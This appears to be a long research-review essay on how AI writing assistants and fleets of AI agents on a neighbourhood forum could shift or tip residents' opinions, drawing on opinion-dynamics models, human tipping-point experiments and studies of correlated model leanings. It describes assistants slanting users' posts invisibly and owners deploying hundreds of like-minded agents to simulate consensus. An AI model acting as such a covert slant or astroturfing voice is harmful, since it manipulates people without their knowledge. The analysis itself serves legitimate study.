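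When a resident's neighbours all use this assistant, the resident takes in a mix of 90% the neighbours' own opinions and 10% ν. This has the same effect as giving 10% of their attention to someone who always says ν, whom the paper calls an "invisible neighbor". Nobody on the forum can block this neighbor or check its profile, because it exists only as a slight slant in everyone's posts.

The researchers compare the long-run shift in average opinion with the AI's one-off bias, which is the average change it would make to people's original opinions in a single edit. The one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − h), and the long-run shift is that bias multiplied by

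(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The result holds when the AI edits everyone's posts by the linear formula, everyone is equally stubborn, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive. Multiplying the two expressions gives the earlier shift formula with a = 1 − m, so an assistant that replaces a tenth of every post's opinion shifts opinion as much as AI agents with a tenth of everyone's attention. For λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9 and the shift is again 19% of the gap.

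The multiplier exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people put half or more of the weight on their original opinions, the network weakens the AI's bias. If they put less than half, the multiplier can approach (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 at λ = 0.3 and 9 at λ = 0.1.

A forum could have both kinds of influence. If the agents and the assistant run on one model and favour the same opinion ν, a 10% attention share for the agents and a 10% slant in residents' posts combine to 19%, and opinion shifts by 31% of the gap. Removing every AI account would still leave the part of the shift that comes from residents' edited posts.

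### From edited posts to changed opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links, simulating the users' opinions and reactions. In the main setting, 40% of users started in favour and average stubbornness was 0.3. A chosen share of users had all their posts edited. The researchers replaced the linear formula with curves fitted to gemma-3-12b's edits.

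Average opinion on abortion began slightly against and stayed there when nobody used the assistant. It moved further towards "in favour" as the share of users with the assistant grew. The researchers also varied stubbornness and the initial split while keeping that share at 60%. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost even and the AI favoured the smaller one. At most, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. By the simple formula, a multiplier that high would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, which means people hold their original opinions very loosely. The multiplier is also a ratio, so it can be large even when opinion changes little, if the one-off bias is small.

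In another simulation, average opinion moved further in the direction of the assistant's bias, even though users relied on the assistant less as their opinions became stronger. The assistant's effect was smaller when users instead became less stubborn the more their neighbours disagreed with them.

So the bias in the edits was measured, but the later changes in people's opinions were simulated. The simulation assumes that users publish the edited text, and that readers pick up the opinion the classifiers detect in it and average it with their own. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested parts of this on people. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers left the AI text unchanged 77% of the time, and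 in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. This supports the assumption that users publish the edited text, at least in an experiment where little was at stake.

Röttger's team also measured the effect on readers. Nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs that people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer, with no detectable difference when it had changed that impression only a little. The effect is real but small, and it comes from a single reading. Nobody has yet tracked it over weeks in a network of people who reply to each other.

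However, Röttger and colleagues found a different distortion from the one in the linear formula. AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, whichever side they were on. An assistant that exaggerates both sides equally moves the average away from the middle, towards the existing majority, rather than pulling everyone towards one opinion. On the street question, it would make the forum look more opposed to the closure, which would work against a bias in favour of it.

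*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the linear formula. It measured how models distort a numerical opinion when they put it into words. Two GPT models exaggerated in both directions, a Llama model shifted all opinions down by the same amount, and a Claude model mainly exaggerated negative opinions. None of these patterns is a steady pull towards one point, though the agents were expressing their own opinions rather than editing other people's posts.

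The shape of f matters because strong exaggeration could restore the threshold. Suppose all residents hold the same opinion x and read each other only through the assistant. Their next opinion is λh + (1 − λ)f(x). This can have two stable values only if f is somewhere steeper than 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.43 when λ is 0.3. Around the midpoint, an opinion 20 points from neutral would have to read as about 29 points away. A population could then stay on one side until a small push moved it to the other. The average exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues found looks too small to produce this effect, although their readers rated extremity on a separate scale, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

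### Telling tipping from gradual shift in a real population

A reversed majority is poor evidence of tipping. If most residents are only slightly against the closure, a small, smooth shift in opinion can turn a vote of 55% against into one of 55% in favour. To detect tipping, researchers would need to ask people how strongly they agree and compare several levels of AI influence.

The most direct way to test for a tipping point is to vary the AI agents' share of attention across many similar forums. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the first 10% of attention closes 19% of the gap and the next 10% only another 13%. In the naming game, the effects grow until a small addition ends the majority. Effects that grow as agents are added therefore suggest an approaching threshold, while shrinking effects suggest a gradual shift. Each forum has to be examined separately, because if they tip at different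 levels, their average will rise smoothly and hide the sudden shifts.

How a single change unfolds can also help distinguish the models. In both the voter model with one-sided agents and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinion moves fastest at the start and then slows down. In the naming game, just above the critical mass, the change nearly pauses partway. A survey would need frequent measurements to detect this pause, and news about the street could easily cause a similar one.

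The models also differ in what happens after the agents are removed. Once a population in the naming game has tipped, it keeps the new word. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people drift back towards their original opinions, and with λ = 0.3 only 3% of the shift is left after ten rounds. But a lasting change doesn't prove that opinion tipped. In the voter model, nothing pulls opinion back after the agents are gone, so on average it stays where they left it. People might also come to regard their new opinion as their own, a possibility the Friedkin–Johnsen model leaves out.

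A temporary shock, such as a week of news coverage, better shows whether opinion has one stable state or two, as long as the number of agents stays the same. With one, opinion returns to its old level after a shock of any size. With two, it recovers from small shocks, but a large enough one moves it permanently to the other state.

Populations with two favoured states may also switch between them without any visible cause. In *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots*, Mobilia (2015) modelled people who switch only when at least two neighbours agree, with committed agents on both sides. When the committed agents are few and evenly matched, nearly everyone else supports one side for a long time and then swings to the other. Above a certain density of committed agents, the swings stop and opinion stays around a single value. Records of many forums might show opinion clustered around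 two values, but that alone wouldn't establish that there is a tipping point. According to Starnini and colleagues, even the ordinary voter model, which has no critical mass, produces two clusters when it has very few committed agents.

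## Tipping-point experiments with people

Experiments with small groups of volunteers let researchers vary the number of committed members and see whether the majority collapses, which they can't do with a real forum's history. In 2018, Centola and colleagues reported that committed minorities of 25% or more overturned a convention in every group they joined, while minorities of 21% or less failed. The 25% figure became famous, but later experiments got quite different results when they changed what people gained from switching or what the options meant to them.

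### Ten groups and one face

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online between July and October 2015 and divided them into ten groups. They added confederates, who secretly followed the researchers' instructions, bringing each group to 20–30 members.

In each round, the members met in random pairs. Both saw the same photograph of a face, which never changed between rounds, and typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. A match earned each of them ten cents and a mismatch cost them ten, although nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. Players didn't know how many people were in the group or whether they had met a partner before.

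At first, players proposed as many as 50 or 60 names, according to Centola's own account in Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. The researchers did not reward group-wide agreement, but every match gave a player a reason to repeat a name, and one name soon took over. The researchers treated the convention as established once no more than two participants deviated from it. Confederates usually typed nothing during this phase, though in a few groups they pushed one name from the start to speed up agreement.

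Then all the confederates in a group began typing the same new name and kept using it until the end. The researchers chose this name from ones that had often won in earlier experiments, so that it would be about as appealing as the old one. An average trial lasted 45 rounds.

The ten groups formed five pairs of equal size. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

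| Confederates' share of the group | Other members using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| 17% to 21% (five groups) | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
| 31% | 100% |

Some people in the first five groups tried the new name, but they tended to go back to the old one. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between converting no one and converting everyone.

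That result also shows how coarse the measurement is. In a group of 24, five confederates make up 21% and six make up 25%, with no possible share in between. Each confederate also took part as often as everyone else, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 25% applies to the share of members or the share of what members hear. The street agents would be less than 25% of the members but would supply at least 25% of what members hear.

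Centola and colleagues predicted a threshold near 25% before they ran the groups, using their memory model and data from an earlier experiment on the same website. That figure is for a large population. For 24 people and 45 rounds, the model predicts that a minority of anywhere from 20% to 30% may succeed or fail. The ten groups therefore split more cleanly than the model predicts, and more groups would probably have included some exceptions. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found in simulations that small populations tip at a smaller committed share than large ones, so a real forum might need a larger share than groups of 24.

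### Were the confederates people or programs?

The 2018 paper doesn't make clear whether the committed members were people or bots. It calls them "confederates" and "actors", and Centola's later account calls them activists. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes them as computer bots. The confederates at least weren't among the recruited participants, since ten groups of 20 or more would need at least 200 members and Centola's team recruited only 194.

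The confederates were probably programs, since they only had to enter the same name every round, which takes a few lines of code. If so, software had already overturned a human convention in 2015, years before language models could hold a conversation. But the players couldn't tell confederates from participants, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have followed partners they knew were programs.

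### When everyone wants to switch

In the 2018 game, people had no reason of their own to prefer either name. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gave players a reason to prefer one option. In their experiment, 1,020 students in San Diego played in 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, and blue became the norm. Then one player after another began to earn more for choosing green, until everyone did.

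When two players chose different colours, both paid a penalty. The penalty was larger when more of the society chose the other colour, so the first people to try green paid the most. There were no confederates, so any change had to start with the players themselves.

The threshold follows from comparing the gain with the penalty. Let b be the extra amount a player earns for choosing green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of players who already choose green. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue it is pq². Choosing green therefore costs an extra p(1 − 2q) in penalties, and it becomes worthwhile once b exceeds this amount. The two are equal at

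q = 0.5 − 0.5 b/p

The threshold is 43% if b is 14% of p, and 30% if b is 40% of p. Some players will move earlier because they hope their example will speed up the change, and Andreoni and colleagues include this in their full model. With plausible values for that hope, they predicted that societies would change if the threshold was below about 35% and stay blue if it was higher.

They ran six societies in each of nine conditions:

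| Condition | Threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
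| Instant feedback on everyone's choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. It also gives the correct outcome for all ten of Centola's groups, even though it doesn't depend on how many past names people remember. The 2018 results are therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than for any particular explanation of it.

These thresholds aren't directly comparable with the 25% figure. Centola's figure is the share of members who never switch back, whereas Andreoni's is the share who must have switched, for whatever reason, before others find it worthwhile to follow. Andreoni's players also all ended up wanting the change, but in the baseline societies they kept choosing the old colour because each would have lost money by switching first.

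The poll is the most relevant result for the street closure. It told players what the others wanted without changing the gain or the penalty, and that was enough to bring about change in five of six societies. A thread with 340 agents in favour of the closure could give residents a similar signal, even if it were false. It would prompt change only among residents who already favoured the closure but were keeping quiet about it. Instant feedback had the opposite effect in most societies. Players attempted fewer switches, apparently because they could see at once how few others had switched. A forum that displays a reliable count of residents' views might protect its majority in the same way.

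### When the options belong to a side

Andreoni's players cared about blue or green only because of the money. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an option carries a political meaning in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. They ran their experiment online in the United States from late October to mid-December 2020, around the presidential election. Their analysis covers 805 people in 68 groups, each of which started with 12 members, either all Democrats or all Republicans.

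Players again met in random pairs and earned more if they chose the same option, 200 points instead of 50. Once a group had a norm, the researchers changed the payments for about half its members, chosen at random. These targeted players now earned 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. The other players' payments stayed the same. The two buttons showed the symbols @ and # in some groups, and pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden in the others. The pictures did not affect pay.

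Every group with the pictures settled on its own party's candidate, and did so faster than the other groups settled on a symbol. The new payments then pulled it towards the opposing candidate. In the final round, the shares who chose the new option were:

| Buttons | Targeted players | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral symbols | 94% | 76% |
| Party pictures | 66% | 22% |

The change spread far beyond the people the researchers had paid to make it when the groups used neutral symbols, but it hardly spread at all with party pictures, and those groups were still divided at the end. About a third of the targeted players gave up at least 150 points in that round rather than press the other side's button. People who felt more strongly about the two parties were less likely to switch, but only in the groups with party pictures.

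In those groups, the targeted players who had switched averaged about 33% of members, above Centola's 25%, but did not get the rest to switch. The comparison is imperfect because these players, unlike confederates, could change back. But the payments and the players' party loyalties were the same whichever buttons a group had. Ehret and colleagues also found some sign that agreeing quickly on the first norm made a group harder to change later, apart from any effect of party loyalty.

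### Looking for 25% elsewhere

Most experiments with people have varied the 2018 design rather than repeated it exactly. One variation, which Ye and Zino describe, used groups of 12 that included two to four computer bots (17% to 33% of members). The bots first helped establish one option, then switched to the other. All players saw what share of the group had chosen each option in the previous round. Some groups followed the bots quickly, some after a delay and some never. A wish to match the others couldn't account for this variety. People also tended to stick with their current choice, and they were drawn to whichever option was gaining support.

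The last tendency could help a minority whose growth people can see. If owners add agents to the forum a few at a time, residents may notice that support for the closure is rising and back it for that reason, even while supporters are still few.

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic search for a common tipping point. It compiles results from simulations and real groups, and finds that change often occurs at around 25%. Individual results ranged from 10% to 43%, and tipping wasn't guaranteed where people resisted. Some of the agreement comes from simulations with similar assumptions. *Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) cites research that found a higher tipping point, 50% to 65%, for using reusable mugs instead of disposable cups.

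History has examples of sudden change, but the size of any minority behind them has rarely been measured. Ye and Zino give the example of the Spanish word for "only", which writers preferred to spell "sólo" for almost a century before swiftly returning to "solo" in the 2010s. A determined group might have caused the change, but Ye and Zino suggest that "solo" may just be easier to type on an American keyboard.

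### From names to opinions

The argument about AI agents depends on human opinion tipping, but the experiments are about names, colours and symbols. Özden thinks the 2018 study is extremely weak evidence about issues people care about, because its players had no stake in which name they used and earned money by matching. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the 25% tipping point to be universal. Centola was less careful in the Atlas of Science article, which applies the figure to movements such as #MeToo and Black Lives Matter.

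Andreoni and colleagues treat their monetary penalty as a stand-in for any harm that comes from standing apart, including punishment, a damaged reputation and people's discomfort at breaking a norm they have absorbed. This is one reason to think the result could apply outside the experiment. A shopkeeper who defends cars in a hostile thread, for example, may lose customers, which is a larger penalty than ten cents.

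People also learn from what others say. A resident who knows little about traffic could reasonably take wide support for the closure as a sign that it would work. Each person persuaded this way adds to the apparent support, so the process reinforces itself even when no one is rewarded for matching others.

*Modelling social norms* reviews a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter that shows how this can lead to tipping. Each person joins once the share of people who have already joined exceeds their own threshold. Suppose a quarter of a forum is firmly in favour of the closure, and the other members' thresholds are spread evenly between 20% and 60%. Support grows from 25% to 34%, then to 52%, 85% and 100%. If the thresholds run from 30% to 70% instead, nobody joins and support stays at 25%. In this model the critical mass depends entirely on how easily the least resistant people move, so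 it need not be 25%.

Deep convictions don't always prevent a rapid shift in opinion. Ehret and colleagues mention that long-standing hostility to same-sex marriage in the United States unravelled within a few years. But this example doesn't show that a committed minority of a particular size caused the change, because laws, new information and younger generations can also change opinion.

People, however, have reasons for their opinions, and Andreoni's formula can express the difference this makes. Suppose a resident likes the street as it is and would lose c by giving up that position, whatever the neighbours say. Then b equals −c, and the resident's threshold becomes 0.5 + 0.5 c/p. If c is 40% of p, the largest penalty, the resident follows only after 70% of the others have switched. If c is greater than p, no majority is large enough. On a forum where people use pseudonyms and can close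 the page, p may be small.

Centola and colleagues ran simulations in which people preferred the old convention, but these don't cover this case. In them, a preference counts only when two people use the same name, so someone who prefers the old name and uses it alone gains nothing. By contrast, a resident who thinks the closure would ruin a shop still cares about the shop when everyone else disagrees.

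Opinions also depend on evidence from outside the group. A face in a photograph has no correct name until the players agree on one, but residents can test their opinions by closing the street for a weekend and counting the customers. If trade goes up, some opponents will change their minds without any pressure from agents. If it collapses, the agents' posts may lose much of their effect.

Identity can make people resist a switch even when evidence and money favour it, as happened with the party pictures. Practical matters can also become tied to identity. Ehret and colleagues give the example of face masks, which became a partisan symbol in the United States early in the pandemic. If support for the closure becomes a mark of one political side, agents that argue for it may harden the other side's opposition.

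The evidence for tipping is strong for conventions but weak for strongly held beliefs. Opinions can tip if people rely heavily on one another's views and have little other information. When people weigh those views against their own reasons, averaging models, which predict a gradual shift, describe the change better.

### What people say and what they believe

The 2018 experiment measured the names people typed for a face, and they had no separate belief about the face to measure. With opinions, people can change their minds without changing their behavior, or the reverse. Andreoni's baseline players preferred green but went on choosing blue. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* argues more generally that shared reasons to change need not produce coordinated change, because those who move first are often worse off for it. In the reverse case, the resident stops arguing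 against the closure but still opposes it.

Studies by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, described in a reader's comment on Özden's article, show how much of this depends on guesses about what other people think. In Saudi Arabia, men who learned what other men thought about women working outside the home were nine percentage points, or 36%, more likely to accept help finding a job for their wives. In the United States, the share of people willing to donate publicly to an anti-immigration group rose from 20% to 33% when they learned that Trump had won their county. Both results could occur without anyone changing their mind about women's work or immigration. The donors, for example, may have felt freer to show views they already held.

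A change in what people say can still lead to a change in belief. Other residents reading the thread can't tell which supporters mean it. If enough opponents fall silent to avoid an argument, newcomers will see a forum that seems to favour the closure and may conclude it's a good idea. To separate changes in belief from changes in what people say, researchers would have to ask people their views privately, when they had nothing to gain from matching others, and ask again some time after the agents had gone.

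### Where the 25% figure fits

The 25% figure fits best where people gain by doing what others do and don't much mind which option wins. Names are the clearest case. Agents could establish whether residents call the street plan "the closure" or "the car-free street", even if they don't change anyone's mind about it. Etiquette is similar, and so are a platform's customs, such as how long a post should be or whether members greet newcomers. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their results to standards of civility and to the kinds of content people share with strangers. Some people hold firm views about rudeness, so 25% should be a rougher guide there than for names.

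New topics are harder to classify. If the council announces a plan nobody has heard of, most residents will have no settled opinion or party line to follow, and they may rely on the first comments they read. In that respect they resemble the players in 2018. But those players already had a convention for the confederates to overturn. Since a new topic has none yet, a minority smaller than 25% might be enough to decide which view the majority adopts. Centola's team relied on a similar effect when it had confederates push one name from the start so that a group would agree sooner.

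## How far AI models lean the same way

Hundreds of agents can determine what residents call a plan, or what newcomers think of it, only if most of the agents favour the same option. The argument's first premise is that agents built on the same or similar models will favour the same option. The evidence for this is strong on many national political issues and on open-ended choices such as names. It is weaker on everyday disputes, and little of it concerns questions as local as the street closure.

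### A common part and an individual part

Suppose someone puts many questions to every agent and records each leaning as a number from 0 to 1. Agent i's leaning on question q is then

x_iq = μ + c_q + e_iq

Here μ is the average over all agents and questions. The common part, c_q, is how far the agents as a group differ from μ on question q. The individual part, e_iq, is how far agent i differs from the group on that question because of its owner's instructions, a different model or randomness in its word choice.

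If leanings have total variance σ², the common part has variance ρσ² and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². When all pairs of agents are equally alike, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' leanings across the questions. One agent's leaning doesn't help to predict another's when ρ = 0, and all agents have identical leanings when ρ = 1. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise divides models' errors into a factor that all models share and noise specific to each.

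The average leaning of n agents on a question is

x̄_q = μ + c_q + (e_1q + e_2q + … + e_nq)/n

Individual parts fall on both sides of zero, so they increasingly cancel as agents join, and the variance of their average shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The common part is the same for every agent, so it doesn't shrink at all. The average therefore has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], whereas n independent agents would have σ²/n. The effective number of independent voices is the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much:

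n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. With 10,000 agents and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.2, the effective number of agents is 10,000/2,000.8, or about five. Adding more agents would hardly raise that number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. At the same correlation, the forum's 400 agents would already have an effective number of 4.95.

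The same arithmetic explains how 340 of those 400 agents could end up on one side. If the agents were independent and each equally likely to favour or oppose the closure, the number in favour would typically be within about 10 of 200, and a count of 340 would practically never occur. With a correlation of 0.2 between agents, the number would typically be within about 90 of 200, and a count of 340 would not be unusual.

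The effective number doesn't show which way the agents lean or how strongly. It could be five whether the agents average 0.51 on the closure, average 0.95, or oppose it. It also leaves out anything in μ, such as a habit of agreeing with any proposal. It doesn't measure influence either, because residents still see 10,000 accounts.

### Copies, relatives and competitors

Agents can resemble each other because they are copies of one model, because the same developer made their models, or because different developers trained their models on overlapping data.

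Copies of a model differ only in their instructions, in what they have read and in chance. Chance matters most on close calls. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put the same everyday disputes to each model several times, and on some disputes the same model gave different verdicts. Four hundred copies could therefore split on a close question, even though each copy would have the same odds of choosing a given side.

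Models from one developer usually share much of their data and training. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared the November 2024 versions of eight models from four families. Each model answered 1,000 differently worded writing requests on each of 212 political issues, and a classifier recorded the position each text took. The researchers measured how much two models' mixes of positions differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Models of different sizes from the same family differed by less than 0.01 on average.

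Models from different developers were almost as close, and the largest average difference was 0.02. The reason is uncertain because companies don't publish enough about their training. The models may have been trained on overlapping data, and some may have learned from text that other models wrote.

Shared errors are good evidence of this similarity, since two models that both answer correctly may agree only because the answer is true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also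 agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so models can share more errors than random choice would predict without being unusually alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The same measure gave 5.8 for the human annotators. All nine models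 were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to 1.6 independent models.

These tasks have right answers or something close to them, so they can't show which side a model would take on the closure. But they do show that using models from different developers provides less independence than it seems to. At Kohli's correlation, even an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent models. If the forum's owners had chosen a wider variety of models, their agents would still have provided far fewer than 400 independent judgements.

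### Names and other open-ended choices

Many forum questions, such as what to call a footbridge, have no right answer and no sides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-question combinations, the model's answers to that question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Some pairs of models produced the same phrases, including "sleek, without compromising" in an advertisement for phone cases.

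The scores exaggerate the effect. For reference, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, though they note that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. These typically score 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a topic and a style, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

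Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The models may just have learned this metaphor from people, who have used it since antiquity. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

For a forum, though, it hardly matters whether people would be equally unoriginal. If residents ask for names for the bridge, many agents may suggest the same one, so the premise that models lean the same way holds well enough for this kind of choice. Owners could weaken this tendency by adding a line to their agents' instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to avoid what other models would write, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

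### When agents respond to each other

All of these measurements test models alone. Agents on a forum also read each other, and a group can reach a position its members didn't start with. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game in which two agents choose between two words at the same time. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and isn't told about a wider group.

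All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B or Llama 3.1 70B. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories. They used eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning and ran each combination of model and pair 1,000 times with 24 agents.

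Interaction between agents sometimes amplified a leaning. Llama and GPT-4o agents that slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their initial preference would suggest. Interaction could also create a leaning, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African". It could even reverse a leaning, as when agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay", though for Llama this happened only in groups of six or more.

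The models also differed in ways that testing single agents would not have revealed. All four had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

A reversal is possible because a test of one agent in a fresh conversation measures only its first choice, when its memory is empty. After that, the outcome depends on how agents react to what they have seen. Suppose agents choose "the Arch" for the footbridge 55% of the time before they meet anyone, and then remember only their last meeting. After a match they repeat the name. After a mismatch they choose "the Bow" 60% of the time. If everyone meets one partner per round and b is the share choosing the Bow, the share in the next round is

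b² + 2b(1 − b) × 0.6

This is larger than b whenever b is between 0 and 1. The Bow's share rises from 45% to 50%, 55% and 60%, and reaches 87% after ten rounds. Someone who tested a single new agent would have predicted the Arch.

Group size matters because luck can decide the outcome in a small group. A few early matches on the Arch could establish it before the agents' tendency to switch to the Bow has much effect. In a large group this luck averages out, as individual differences in leaning do, and the copies' shared way of reacting determines the result. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests a group of ten could therefore miss what a group of 1,000 will do.

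The study has no mixed groups, its agents can all meet each other, and, unlike the street agents, they earn points for matching. It also concerns words rather than opinions. Flint and colleagues found that leanings still arose among neutral agents and grew with group size when agents gave short reasons for their choices, but they have not yet tested reversal thoroughly in that version. The result is most relevant to names and other conventions. For opinions, it is a reason to test agents in conversation with each other before assuming they will keep their initial leaning.

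### Opinions, topic by topic

The evidence that AI models lean the same way is strongest on national political issues. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues compared models with US voters on 20 issues, and every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but three. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models through role-play and found a similar lean. Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied too much between scenarios to distinguish that average from zero.

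The most recent comparison comes from Sweden's 2026 election. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six current models write about 107 policy proposals, using 77 kinds of request, and scored the texts from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour). They then correlated the models' average positions across the proposals:

| Model | Average correlation with the other five |
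|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.82 |
| Claude | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.79 |
| GPT | 0.77 |
| Grok | 0.63 |

The formula for effective voices gives about 1.2 for the six together. That is probably too low for individual agents, because averaging over 77 requests removes most of the variation between single posts.

Two differences between the models don't show up in the correlations. GPT ranked the proposals much as the others did, but it wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107, so agents that run on it would add little to either side. Grok took a different side on some issues. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, where the others averaged 0.83. It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, at 1.22, while the others averaged almost zero. On migration, crime and gender, whether a forum's agents share a bias depends on how many of them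 run on Grok.

Models agree less reliably on foreign affairs, because a model's position can depend on where it was developed and on the language of the conversation. The IssueBench models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen, the only model from a Chinese developer, usually wrote positively about China's political system, while the others were more negative. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir and the Aegean islands. Changing the language of the request shifted the models' positions more than any other method it tried. Agents with identical weights might therefore lean differently on a Turkish forum than on a Greek one.

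Models agree closely on moral questions where people do too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short, clear cases to people and to models. Three leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The gap between models and people was larger in the reasons they chose. When judging everyday actions, the models' choices of moral principles overlapped by 69% on average, compared with 42% for people. Agents might reach an ordinary verdict but repeat the same justification for it, which would give a thread a narrower range of arguments than its number of participants suggests.

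Models agree less on messier cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.62, where 1 is complete agreement. The models were older than Machidon's, but the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference in agreement.

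Developers also seem to give their models somewhat different priorities. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put twelve models through more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values, and found systematic differences between model families. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences between developers, but most models gave the moral concerns typical of liberals more weight than US adults do. That study's sample was small. Agents therefore seem likely to lean the same way on broad moral themes, but they could divide over a dispute between two neighbours almost as people do.

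**Questions the owner has covered.** Instructions can override a leaning on nearly any of these topics. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for text in favour of a proposal, the models complied in 83% to 93% of cases on average, and in at least 97% when asked for text against. An ideological instruction weakened or even reversed the bias models add when editing posts, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. But the IssueBench results suggest that strong leanings are harder to override than weak ones. A persona with political views could therefore make one agent lean differently from the rest, while a persona that only makes it cheerful or formal gives it no position on the closure.

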